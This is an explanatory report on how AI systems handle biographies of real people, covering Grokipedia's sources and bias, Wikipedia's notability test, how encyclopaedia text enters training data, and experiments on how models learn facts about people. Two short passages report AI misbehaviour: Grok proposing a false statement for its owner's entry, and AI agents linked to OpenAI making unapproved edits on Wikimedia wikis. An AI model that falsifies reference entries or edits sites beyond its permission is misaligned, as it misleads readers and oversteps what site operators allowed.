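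Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded nearly the whole site in its first days. They found that 56% of the articles carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these were very close to the originals. Grok had rewritten the rest more freely, including most of the biographies. Among the rewritten articles, 11.7% cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the Wikipedia articles on the same subjects.

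Wikipedia's blacklist is a questionable standard for a rival whose founder rejects Wikipedia's judgement of sources, and Triedman was a part-time contractor for the Wikimedia Foundation's paid data service. But a separate set of reliability scores, which combined ratings from several groups of experts, supported the same conclusion.

Some of the citations, 1,050 in all, were links to conversations that people had held with the chatbot Grok and then shared on X. One was cited for a sentence about Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. The user had begun that conversation by asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok's answer ended with a warning that some of it was speculative. This was circular reporting without a journalist in between, because a model's answer to a loaded question became a source for the same company's encyclopaedia.

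The site has changed a good deal since then. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025), revised with newer data collected in September 2026, compared the sources of 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with those of their Grokipedia counterparts. Grokipedia had 21.8 citations per 1,000 words and Wikipedia had 34.0. Social media posts, personal blogs and similar material made up nearly five times as large a share of Grokipedia's citations as of Wikipedia's, while the share of academic work was about 2.7 times as large on Wikipedia. In the group of articles that includes biographies, sport and entertainment, fewer than 5% of Grokipedia's citations were academic, compared with 14% of Wikipedia's.

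The launch study had found more academic websites among Grokipedia's hundred most-cited sites than among Wikipedia's. The two results may not conflict, because the later study classified each cited work separately, so a scholarly book counted as academic even if the link went to Google Books. The type of source is also only a rough guide to quality, since a novelist's own post is a better source for her birthday than a journal article that mentions it in passing.

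### How Grokipedia describes politicians

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. It used a classifier, a program that estimates from each sentence how likely its author is to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. A biography's lean was the difference between the averages of these two estimates. In February 2026, Grokipedia's version leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of the Republicans and 53% of the Democrats, though the Democrats' biographies had nearly the same average lean on both sites.

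This looks like favouritism towards one party, but it may not be. For the 1,022 politicians who had voted in Congress, Koch and Posztos also had a standard score based on those votes, with liberals below zero and conservatives above. The line that best fitted the difference between the two sites was:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

A politician with a score of 0, exactly in the middle, therefore shifts right by 0.067. A conservative with a score of 0.5 shifts right by about 0.18, and a liberal with a score of −0.5 shifts left by about 0.05. The shift is zero at about −0.3, an ordinary score for a Democrat, so the shifts of Democrats on either side of it roughly cancel out. Grokipedia seems to exaggerate politicians' existing positions and, to a smaller extent, to move politicians in general to the right. Republicans whose races had attracted money from Musk's political action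 committee showed no clear extra shift.

In one example, Wikipedia reports that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion in 2019. Grokipedia's sentence about the signing begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier rates the Grokipedia sentence as almost certainly written by a conservative, although a neutral writer might have included the same words to explain why he signed. The classifier can't reliably separate describing a position from endorsing it, so some of the measured shift may come from longer descriptions of what politicians believe.

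Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked four language models to rate articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles as biased. These percentages mean little, because Claude rated only a quarter of all the articles as neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9% as neutral. The comparison between the two sites is more informative, because all four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. The ratings also suggested that Wikipedia favoured socially liberal politicians.

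Neither study checked whether the statements in the biographies were true. Descriptions of politicians are also the most likely to be slanted, so the results are weaker evidence about how Grokipedia would describe a novelist.

### Correcting a Grokipedia entry

Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, found a false claim in her own entry that her team at Stanford had censored millions of tweets during the 2020 American election. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, she describes reporting the errors to the chatbot and waiting about two weeks for it to fix them.

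At its best, Grokipedia was much faster than that. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, cite a median of about three minutes for a decision in the first months. Grok approved roughly three-quarters of the suggested factual updates, and by early 2026 it was also proposing most of the changes itself. Columbia Journalism Review reports that in January Grok proposed adding a false statement to Musk's entry that some newly released files had never mentioned him.

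Grokipedia stopped deciding on suggested corrections after 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson looked at more than 34,000 pages and found 13,002 suggestions waiting and no announcement from the company. An earlier mass rewrite had also left many approved corrections marked as rejected, even where the new text appeared to include them. Grok began checking articles and handling suggestions again in late September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). So for five months, people had no working way to get a false statement in their entry changed on the site.

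Wikipedia's volunteers can be slow too, but no company can stop them all from editing at once. Another drawback of training on Grokipedia is that much of it is either copied from Wikipedia or generated by another model. Developers can get a more current version of the copied text from Wikipedia. At launch, the articles adapted from Wikipedia carried Wikipedia's licence, and xAI's own licence covers the others.

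Grokipedia may have benefited Wikipedia. According to Mehdizadeh and colleagues, Leung and Strumpf studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that those with a Grokipedia counterpart afterwards received more readers and more human edits. Editing increased more where the two versions differed more.

### Who gets a Wikipedia article

Most people have no encyclopaedia page, and many would never want one. Wikipedia uses a test called notability to decide who can have an article. In general, reliable publications that are independent of the person must have covered them in some depth. Interviews on a publisher's website don't count, nor does a list of prizes that mentions the name once. Editors also use special guidelines for some professions, so a novelist can qualify by writing a well-known book that several independent publications have reviewed.

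The test measures how much others have written about someone. This is practical, because volunteers need independent sources to check an article against, but it means that important people can fail the test. Vlahos and colleagues looked for articles on 6,846 people who had served in governments between 2016 and 2023, and found matching pages on English Wikipedia and Grokipedia for only 1,836.

In May 2018 a Wikipedia reviewer declined a draft article about the physicist Donna Strickland because its references did not show that she qualified for one. In October she won a Nobel Prize, and an article appeared that day. Strickland had already been president of the Optical Society, a major scientific body, so she probably met the guideline for academics when the draft was declined.

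Women were the subjects of about 15% of English Wikipedia's biographies in 2014 and about 20% in both 2022 and 2025. Part of the gap exists because newspapers and reference books paid less attention to women in the past, which leaves Wikipedia's editors with fewer sources to cite. The editors also contribute to it. In *Ms. Categorized* (2021), the sociologist Francesca Tripodi found that they were more likely to propose deleting a woman's biography than a man's when both met Wikipedia's criteria for inclusion.

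Women's share of biographies would change slowly even if editors treated everyone alike from now on. Suppose there are 2 million biographies and 400,000 of them are about women. To raise the share from 20% to 30%, volunteers would have to add about 286,000 articles about women and none about men. For many years, a model that learns about people mainly from Wikipedia will therefore have human-checked text about far more men than women.

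### More errors about subjects without a page

*WILDHALLUCINATIONS* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how accurately models describe subjects that have no Wikipedia page. The researchers took 7,919 subjects from real conversations between users and chatbots, and about half of the subjects had no page. They asked 15 models for a paragraph on each subject, which produced 118,785 answers. A program then split each answer into single claims and compared them with web pages about the subject.

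All eight models in the comparison did worse on subjects without a Wikipedia page. People were one of the harder categories. For GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, 88% of claims about people were supported, compared with 92% of its claims overall. For the small model Mistral-7B, the figures were 59% and 75%. However, the comparison between subjects with and without a page combined all categories, and many of the subjects were things like software, places and video games rather than people.

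That comparison also used a strict score, in which an answer failed if it contained a single unsupported claim or if the model declined to answer, so some of the drop may come from models sensibly admitting they knew nothing. Zhao and colleagues also reviewed a sample by hand and found that between 19% and 27% of the claims the checking program had marked as unsupported were not real errors. These mistakes could have made the gap look larger, because a true claim about an obscure person is harder to confirm on the web.

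People without a Wikipedia article also tend to have fewer news reports, reviews and interviews, so a model has less to learn from. Even a real gap therefore wouldn't show that writing an article would fix the problem.

Web search helped the models less than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues examined 119 claims that two models with web search had made and the checker had rejected. In about 44% of cases, the model had found the right page and still got the fact wrong. In about 18%, web pages conflicted. For example, two pages gave the same Microsoft scientist different job titles. When a person has no encyclopaedia article, a model has to rely on pages like these, which nobody is responsible for checking against each other.

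The models in that test are at least two years old, and models have improved a great deal since. No newer study appears to have repeated the comparison between people with and without a page. The closest recent evidence is Wang and Song's 2026 test, in which all three models claimed to recognise some invented names. Those names had no pages of any kind, so the models should have recognised none of them.

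### What to do for someone without a page

The simplest option is for the model to reply that it has no reliable information, which is nearly always right for private people. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, needed no biography, and writing one to protect him would have created a public record of a man who had never sought attention. Declining is harder to get right when a private person shares a name with someone famous or notorious, because the training data then contains plenty of text about the name and the model has to detect that the question may be about somebody else.

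A novelist with two books from a small press and one review in a local paper wouldn't pass the notability test, but a bookseller might still ask a chatbot what she has written. The chatbot should be able to answer. Her own website is the best source for that, and a model that uses it can say that the information comes from her. The model should leave out any self-praise on the site, such as a claim that she is the finest stylist of her generation. A developer would need to confirm that the site is hers, perhaps by checking that her publisher links to it.

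The site is not enough if she is in a dispute, or if people have confused her with someone else. The third option is for a person to write a short description from her site, the library record and the review, check each statement, and ask her whether anything is wrong. Unlike Wikipedia's volunteers, this writer could accept her word for her year of birth, as long as the description names her as the source. For a claim about her conduct, the writer would record her word as her answer, not as the finding. She would also need a named person to contact when something changes.

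A company could afford this work on a modest scale. At half an hour each, 100,000 descriptions would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 people working full time for a year, plus the time needed to keep them up to date. Choosing the 100,000 people would be harder. If a company picked them by how often newspapers had mentioned them, it would reproduce Wikipedia's gaps, including the shortage of women. Library records would be a better starting list for authors, because cataloguers make records even for books that nobody reviewed.

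## How do reference pages get into training data, and how much do they weigh?

Wikipedia's text gets into training data in two main ways. Developers can download a snapshot of the site and clean it, or they can collect web pages in bulk, which brings in Wikipedia articles and other sites' copies of them. Wikipedia's share of the training data is usually small. In the training sets discussed below, it ranges from under 0.1% to nearly 9% of the text, and the highest figure includes Wikipedia's sister sites.

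A model trains on less of a reference page than a reader sees. Someone who opens the page about the invented novelist Nerys Valcombe can check a footnote, notice a warning at the top or look up who added a sentence. Developers remove nearly all of the footnotes, warnings and edit history before training.

### From the live page to plain text

A snapshot can include a bad edit that nobody has reverted yet. The snapshots that developers normally use leave out earlier versions, so they don't show how old a sentence is. The snapshot's date is usually in the file name, not the article, so if a model trained on Emily St. John Mandel's outdated page, the training text would not have shown how old the page was.

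Most snapshots consist of wikitext, the text and markup that editors type. Developers remove the markup to get ordinary prose. A citation sits between a pair of tags inside the passage it supports, and cleaning programs usually delete the tags and everything between them. They usually also delete the "citation needed" mark and the banner warning that a biography of a living person needs more sources. Both are templates, short codes that Wikipedia's software turns into text when someone opens the page.

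Suppose an editor has put that banner on Valcombe's page and marked the former student's claim "citation needed". Cleaning removes both warnings, so the claim looks as well supported as the prize.

Templates can also hold facts. Editors often enter a birth date through a template that calculates the person's age, and a program that deletes every template would turn Valcombe's first sentence into "Nerys Valcombe (born ) is a British novelist". The French company Pleias used a different kind of snapshot for Common Corpus, an open training set of about two trillion tokens that it described in a June 2025 paper. This snapshot contains the finished web pages, with all the text that readers see. Clayoquot and Bayer point out in *Wikipedia's political bias; "Ethical" LLMs accede to copyright owners' demands* that the Pleias paper doesn't show how much difference using this snapshot made.

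Developers drop some pages entirely, including redirects, which send readers from one title to another. If Valcombe had once published under another surname, a redirect might have been the clearest sign that both names belonged to the same person.

Training datasets usually leave out talk pages too. Johnson and colleagues found only one-off collections of them and no standard cleaned dataset. On a talk page, a reader can learn that editors have argued over a sentence for months, or why they left something out. The Common Pile, another open training set from June 2025, does include talk pages. Including them could make things worse for living people, because an editor who explains why a rumour doesn't belong in an article often has to describe the rumour.

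Developers then filter the text for quality and offensive language. One widely used training set, C4, comes from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a US nonprofit has collected since about 2008. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) describes how C4's makers discarded documents that contained obscene words. This filter could remove a novelist's biography because of one book's title, and the model would then learn about the novelist only from other pages that passed. The makers of the Common Pile decided that text from the Wikimedia sites didn't need a filter for toxic language.

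Some of what cleaning removes is available separately. The Foundation's paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, offers structured datasets that divide each article into sections and include the infobox, the panel of basic facts beside many biographies. They also include "credibility signals" such as RevertRisk, a score for how likely editors are to undo an edit. A developer could use this score to replace a suspicious new version of Valcombe's page with the previous one. In February 2025 Wikimedia Enterprise announced a partnership under which Pleias uses such data, but Pleias's paper on Common Corpus doesn't mention it.

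Pleias also turned Wikidata into plain text for training. A record that links three codes becomes a line such as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". Clayoquot and Bayer think this may be the first release of Wikidata for pretraining. The format suits simple facts, but the published example has no source or date, and text like it wouldn't show why a record gave two different years of birth.

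### Copies on other sites

The same text often appears on many web pages, so developers try to remove duplicates. The C4 dataset includes only one copy of any three consecutive sentences that appeared more than once. If a bookshop's website had copied three consecutive sentences from Valcombe's Wikipedia entry, C4 might include the bookshop's copy and omit those sentences from the Wikipedia article.

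Many duplicates still get through. Cheng and colleagues found two documents in C4 that shared a run of three sentences and differed only in spacing. In other training sets, they found many near-copies of Wikipedia articles, including some that differed only in footnote numbers. These numbers can remain in a copy even when the notes are missing.

Copies can bring Wikipedia's text into a training set even when developers have tried to keep it out. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a large set of web pages whose makers blocked every address on wikipedia.org. They did this to show that ordinary web pages could produce a good model without well-known sources, not because they doubted Wikipedia's quality. They also wanted to let others add a clean copy of Wikipedia later without duplicating it.

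RefinedWeb's makers blocked Wikipedia itself, but Cheng and colleagues found Wikipedia text in the dataset that had come from other sites. They searched for the 5,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles and counted a match when a document differed from some past version by less than a fifth of its length. They also measured how well a model trained only on RefinedWeb predicted each article's wording in monthly versions from 2016 to 2023. The model did best on versions from around January 2020. The most-edited articles are probably also among the most copied, so these results may not apply to a minor novelist's page.

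An error about a living person is harder to correct in copies of a Wikipedia article than in the original, because Wikipedia's editors can't change copies on other sites. After Wikipedia hid the false article about John Seigenthaler, two websites still showed it, and a crawler could have saved it from either one. Old copies can also outnumber the current article in a training set.

### How often developers repeat a source

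Developers don't have to use each source once. They can go through a good source several times and use only part of a poor one. The share of training text that comes from a source is its mixing ratio:

mixing ratio = (tokens in the source × number of repetitions) ÷ total tokens in training

English Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens available for training GPT-3, or 0.6%, according to figures OpenAI published in 2020. OpenAI raised this share to 3% of the training text by going through Wikipedia about 3.4 times, while using less than half of the available web pages. The Pile, an open training set from the same year, includes a March 2020 snapshot of Wikipedia three times.

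| Training text | Year | Share from Wikipedia | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3% | About 3.4 |
| The Pile | 2020 | About 1.5% | 3 |
| OLMo 2, main stage | 2024 | Under 0.1% | 1 |
| Common Pile | 2025 | 8.6%, including sister sites and talk pages | 6 |

In the main training stage of OLMo 2, an open model from the US nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, Wikipedia and its sister site for textbooks supplied about 3.7 billion of 3.9 trillion tokens. That share is about a thirtieth of GPT-3's, mainly because developers now use far more web text. But the model still trained on every article in the snapshot once, compared with about three times for GPT-3. The institute then trained it further on a much smaller selection of higher-quality text. Wikipedia made up about 7% of one version of that selection, so the model trained on the articles again. Wikipedia's share of the training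 data is therefore a poor guide to how often a model trains on any one biography, and it also excludes copies of the biography on other websites.

The Common Pile contains only text that is out of copyright or under an open licence, which excludes most of the web and so makes Wikipedia's share look large. Its makers trained a separate small model on each of the larger sources and used the models' performance to decide how often to repeat each source. In the filtered data, English Wikipedia, its sister sites and their talk pages made up 57.4 of 1,838.3 gigabytes, or 3.1%. Six repetitions raised their share less than sixfold, to 8.6%, because 18 other sources also got six repetitions.

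One of those 18 was an archive of chat messages about Ubuntu, a computer operating system, which is not a biographical reference. A high weight means that a source seemed useful for training a model in general, not that the developers checked whether its statements about people were true.

Claims about Wikipedia's importance to AI are often stronger than these figures support. In 2023 Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's head of product and technology, wrote that Wikipedia was almost always the largest source of training data for language models. Clayoquot and Bayer point out that in the study she cited, Wikipedia came second, with 0.19% of the tokens, behind a collection of patents. They suggest that researchers may have relied so heavily on Wikipedia partly because it was easy to download.

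The leading laboratories disclose very little about this. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company had built the training set, citing competition and safety. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not publish mixing ratios for their current models. Outsiders can't tell whether one of these models was trained on Valcombe's entry once, ten times or not at all, or on which version.

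### Paying for access, and crawling without paying

Anyone can download and reuse Wikipedia's text for free, as long as they follow its licence. Companies that sign up with Wikimedia Enterprise therefore pay for fast, reliable access, not for permission. In *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) date the service to 2021 and identify Google as its first paying customer. Google had previously donated more than $10 million to the Wikimedia Foundation, but was not obliged to continue.

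The Wikimedia Foundation's agreements with AI companies reveal little about training. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* reports that Amazon and Meta already had unannounced agreements when the Foundation named them as partners in January 2026. The financial terms are not public. Wright (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion* that the companies pay to use Wikipedia's content for training new models. Wikimedia Enterprise states only that its partners "integrate human-governed knowledge into their platforms", which could equally mean looking up pages to answer questions.

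Another criticism of the agreements is that they are, as *Mining the commons* puts it, "uncomfortably close to enclosure", the historical fencing-off of shared land for private gain. The comparison seems too strong as long as the ordinary snapshots remain free to everyone. But access to the finished-page snapshots has become slightly more restricted. The Foundation had offered them on its public download site since 2021, but by mid-2025 users needed a free Wikimedia Enterprise account.

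Many companies collect the pages with crawlers instead, which costs the Foundation money. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used for images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated programs. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. This is because Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, while crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, which have to come from the main data centres. A page like Valcombe's may therefore have more bot visitors than human ones.

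One Wikipedia editor replied that the Foundation was partly to blame, because it had offered no bulk download of its images for over a decade. Mueller answered that crawlers also took material already available in snapshots or through Wikimedia Enterprise. She thought companies probably preferred a tool that worked on every website to one made for Wikimedia.

In October 2026, the Foundation reported millions of automated requests from AI agents that it linked to OpenAI. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) reports that the agents mostly visited Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons, the media library, and that the Foundation thought they might have contributed to a partial failure of Wikidata's query service in May. The agents also made unapproved edits, mostly on test pages that ordinary readers don't see. TechSpot's *Wikipedia says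 rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis* quotes Deckelmann's request that website owners be able to "easily identify" such systems and choose how to deal with them. Neither article shows that the agents were collecting training data.

### Credit under the licence

Wikipedia's licence has two main conditions. Anyone who republishes the text must credit it, and anyone who adapts it must release the new version under the same terms, a rule known as share-alike. The copyright belongs to the volunteers who wrote the text, not to the Wikimedia Foundation.

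These conditions are hard to apply to a trained model. A developer can easily list Wikipedia as a source, but crediting the article behind a particular answer is much harder because nothing in the model links a fact to a page. The team building the KL3M training set asked the Foundation what it expected. According to Clayoquot and Bayer, the Foundation replied that a general notice to customers "would not be an adequate solution". The team then left Wikipedia out. Another project, SILO, kept Wikipedia out of training but put it in a separate store of documents that the model retrieves from when it answers. SILO's developers can change or remove a document in that store at any time, which would also make it easier to correct a biography.

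Most developers have been less cautious. Pleias and the Common Pile team both trained models on Wikipedia and released them under a licence with no share-alike rule. This may be legal in the United States if training counts as fair use, an exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission. In that case, the conditions of Wikipedia's licence don't apply to training.

The Foundation now largely accepts that argument for training but not for retrieval. On 29 October 2026 it asked to file a brief in the New York copyright case that includes The New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports the Foundation's view that training was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. A chatbot that did this with Wikipedia would have to credit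 it and follow the share-alike rule. The judge had not decided whether to accept the brief when Rijo's article appeared on 2 November.

Credit would help Valcombe find the source of a false statement. If a chatbot linked to the page behind the statement, she could see whether the error was on Wikipedia and, if so, ask editors to fix it. If the page was correct, she would know to complain to the chatbot's maker instead, as James Keene did to Google.

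Links also bring people to Wikipedia, and some of those people become editors or donors. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that search engines' share of Wikipedia's human traffic fell from 48% in 2022 to 36% in 2025, and that the drop in visits from Google explains nearly all of the site's loss of human readers over that period. With fewer readers, an error on a little-known person's page is likely to go unnoticed for longer and end up in more snapshots.

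## How does a language model learn facts about a person from text?

Tracing a model's facts about a real person to their source is hard because the leading laboratories don't publish their training text. Even when the text is public, the same fact may appear on hundreds of pages in slightly different words. Researchers get around both problems by writing biographies of thousands of invented people, training a small model on them and testing it on each person's details. Those details appear nowhere else, so a correct answer must come from the biographies unless it is a lucky guess.

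### The standard experiment

Most later studies follow a design by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a random date of birth, city of birth, university, subject and employer. The employer determined a sixth detail, the city where the person worked. They turned each detail into a sentence, choosing from about 50 templates. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications and worked for Meta.

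Allen-Zhu and Li first trained the model on all of the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", along with the answers, to teach it to answer questions. Then they tested it with the same questions about the other half, whose biographies it had trained on but about whom it had never seen a question. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the right answer exactly.

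In the simplest version, each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order. The model could continue these biographies almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions. It did best on dates of birth, at 33%, probably because the date always came straight after the name. More training didn't help, and a model with 682 million parameters failed in the same way after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

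Varying the text raised the model's accuracy. When each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences in a fixed order, accuracy rose to 41%. With five different orders of the same sentences instead, it was 70%, and with both kinds of variation, it was 96.6%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's details from the model's internal activity partway through a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier predicted the employer correctly only 2% of the time until it reached the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the details before it, so that a certain birthday followed by a certain university led to Meta. A question contains only the person's name, so the model couldn't answer it. When the model had been trained on varied biographies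 of each person, the classifier was right nearly 100% of the time as soon as the name appeared, because the model had linked each detail directly to the name.

If this holds for real pages, training three times on the Wikipedia entry for Nerys Valcombe, the invented novelist, would be less useful than training once on the entry, once on a review and once on her publisher's page. Her year of birth should be one of the easier facts to learn from the entry alone, since Wikipedia puts it right after the name.

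Allen-Zhu and Li also found two ways to improve a model's answers about people with only one biography. When they mixed the questions about half of the people into the first stage of training, instead of saving them for later, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. Adding a second group of 100,000 invented "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, raised accuracy on the people with one biography from 4.4% to 86.8%, although those people's own biographies had not changed. A model that has learned to link details to names for some people seems to do the same for others.

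The added text had to resemble the biographies; ordinary encyclopaedia articles and books didn't have the same effect. Wikipedia's biographies have a common layout, so Valcombe's entry probably benefits from the many entries on better-known novelists. An unusual page on her own website might benefit less.

### Two bits per parameter

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one birth city out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and picking one of the 67,200 possible dates of birth takes about 16. All the facts about one invented person, excluding the name, add up to about 47.6 bits.

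They trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on up to 10 million people, and counted exposures, the occasions in training on which the model meets a given fact in any wording. The most a model could store was roughly:

- 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact;
- 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

No model in the 1,000-exposure tests had a capacity above 2.3 bits per parameter, and the number of layers made little difference. Rewriting each biography 40 times with another language model reduced the capacity only slightly, so the variety that makes facts retrievable takes up little extra room, though the rewriting can introduce errors. Storing each parameter of a finished model in 8 bits instead of 16 barely reduced the capacity, but storing it in 4 bits cut the capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. A model compressed to run on a phone could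 therefore lose facts about people.

By this measure, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together. Even at 1 bit per parameter, it could store the facts about roughly 147 million people like Anya Briar Forger, not counting their names. The estimate extrapolates well beyond the largest model they trained, but it suggests that when a large model gets Valcombe wrong, the main reason is more likely to be that other text competes for the model's capacity than that the capacity is too small.

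### Useful text among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the effect of other text by filling seven-eighths of the training text with "junk" biographies of 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the model learned almost nothing about them. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model's capacity for useful facts was one-twentieth of what it was without the junk.

When they then put a special token at the start of every useful biography, capacity was only 2 times lower. The table compares the capacity for useful facts in each case with the capacity after 100 exposures without junk data.

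| Exposures to each useful fact | Junk, no mark | Junk, useful text marked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times lower | 2 times lower |
| 300 | 3 times lower | About the same |
| 600 | 1.5 times lower | – |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times lower | – |

The effect depended heavily on the kind of junk. When the other seven-eighths of the training text described just 1,000 people over and over, the model's capacity for useful facts didn't fall at all. It fell when the junk was full of details that rarely recurred, such as the serial number of a random product on a web page, an example Allen-Zhu and Li give.

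The paper compares the mark to adding "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, though its experiments didn't include that mark. Nobody told the model what the mark meant. The facts that followed it came up again later in training, so learning them improved the model's predictions, while learning the one-off details in the junk did not.

The mark therefore indicated which text contained learnable facts, but not whether those facts were true. The junk biographies were rare, not false. If the marked biographies had consistently given the same wrong birthday for each person, the model would presumably have learned it just as well. Marking Wikipedia's text might help a model learn Wikipedia's claims about Valcombe, including the misprinted year of birth. The same kind of mark could also help it learn a false story that a gossip site repeated on hundreds of pages.

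Others have since tried marks on real web text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained on 60 billion tokens, with each page's web address in front, did as well on a set of general tests as a model trained on 100 billion tokens without the addresses. Labels that gave each page's quality score made no noticeable difference, which is further evidence that the benefit doesn't come from telling a model which pages are good.

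The studies disagree about how much of the address matters. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that the site's name worked about as well as the full address, and suggested that marks help by grouping pages from the same source or on the same topic. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the site's name helped but the full address helped more. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) used text generated from artificial grammars and found that marks improved results when the prompt was long enough to reveal what kind of text it was. Marks may therefore not help with a question as short as "When was Nerys Valcombe born?"

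### Do models learn more from reliable sources?

A developer who wants a model to prefer checked pages would need it to learn more from sources that have been right before. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports a small effect of this kind.

In one experiment, researchers gave real famous people random code names, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They then fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements linking code names to people, along with questions and answers about those people that used the code names. Each statement began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. One tag appeared only on statements that agreed with the questions and answers, and the other only on statements that didn't.

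Next, they trained the model on new statements, each with one of the two tags, without any questions and answers. All the new statements were correct, but the model learned more from those with the first tag. The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters. It weakened when the first tag was less reliable. In one test, the model did better on statements with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, a result that remains unexplained.

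Word order also mattered. The model learned very little from statements that put the person before the code name, which fits an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A model trained on Valcombe's entry might therefore list her books but fail to name the author of *Nine Winters*. Reviews could help because they often mention the book first.

In this experiment, a "reliable" source was one that agreed with the rest of the training text. Agreement is a reasonable guide to accuracy on most subjects, but it works badly for a correction, which disagrees with other pages because those pages are wrong.

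Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote two contradictory sets of biographies for them, each in a different style. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on both sets and checked which version it assigned a higher probability. The model favoured newspaper style over social media style 60.7% of the time, and correct spelling over poor spelling 59.5% of the time. It showed almost no preference between newspaper and scientific styles. The preference was strongest for dates of birth, where the model favoured newspaper style over social media style 77.6% of the time. In a separate family of models, the preference grew with model size.

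Li and colleagues suspected that models learn to prefer formal text in pretraining because it agrees with other text more often. To test this, they attached the names of two groups of made-up newspapers to some biographies and controlled how often each group agreed with the rest of the text. The model showed almost no preference when both groups agreed equally often, but it came to favour a group that agreed more often, even on facts about people for whom there was no other evidence.

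This could help or hurt someone like Valcombe. A well-edited encyclopaedia entry would have a modest advantage over a sloppy post that contradicts it, but a false claim in fluent newspaper prose would have the same advantage over a true correction that she typed in a hurry on her website. If five library catalogues had also copied the wrong year from her publisher, most sources would give the wrong year.

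Models show similar preferences when they are given the conflicting text along with the question, as in retrieval. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or organisation, and named an invented source for each table. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts, but repeating the claim from a weaker source could reverse the preference. A fine-tuning method reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Most models seldom chose the option that the question couldn't be answered, even when neither table had a source.

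Researchers have not yet settled how a system should choose between conflicting sources. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many experiments reward a model for following whatever passage it receives. It proposes testing the same question with both true updates and plausible false ones, and counting how often the model changes its answer when it shouldn't.

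### A threshold for learning anything at all

The junk in the capacity study contained almost nothing a model could learn, whereas ordinary web text is full of grammar, common knowledge and other patterns that improve a model's predictions. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with real web pages and found that a fairly small change in the mixture can take a model from learning almost none of the biographies to learning most of them.

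One model with 410 million parameters was trained on text that included biographies of 1.28 million people. Its accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training text, but was about 80% when they made up 40%. The change was more gradual in a model with 70 million parameters and biographies of 320,000 people. As the share of biographies rose from 25% to 30%, 40% and 45%, that model's accuracy rose from under 1% to 7%, 40% and 58%.

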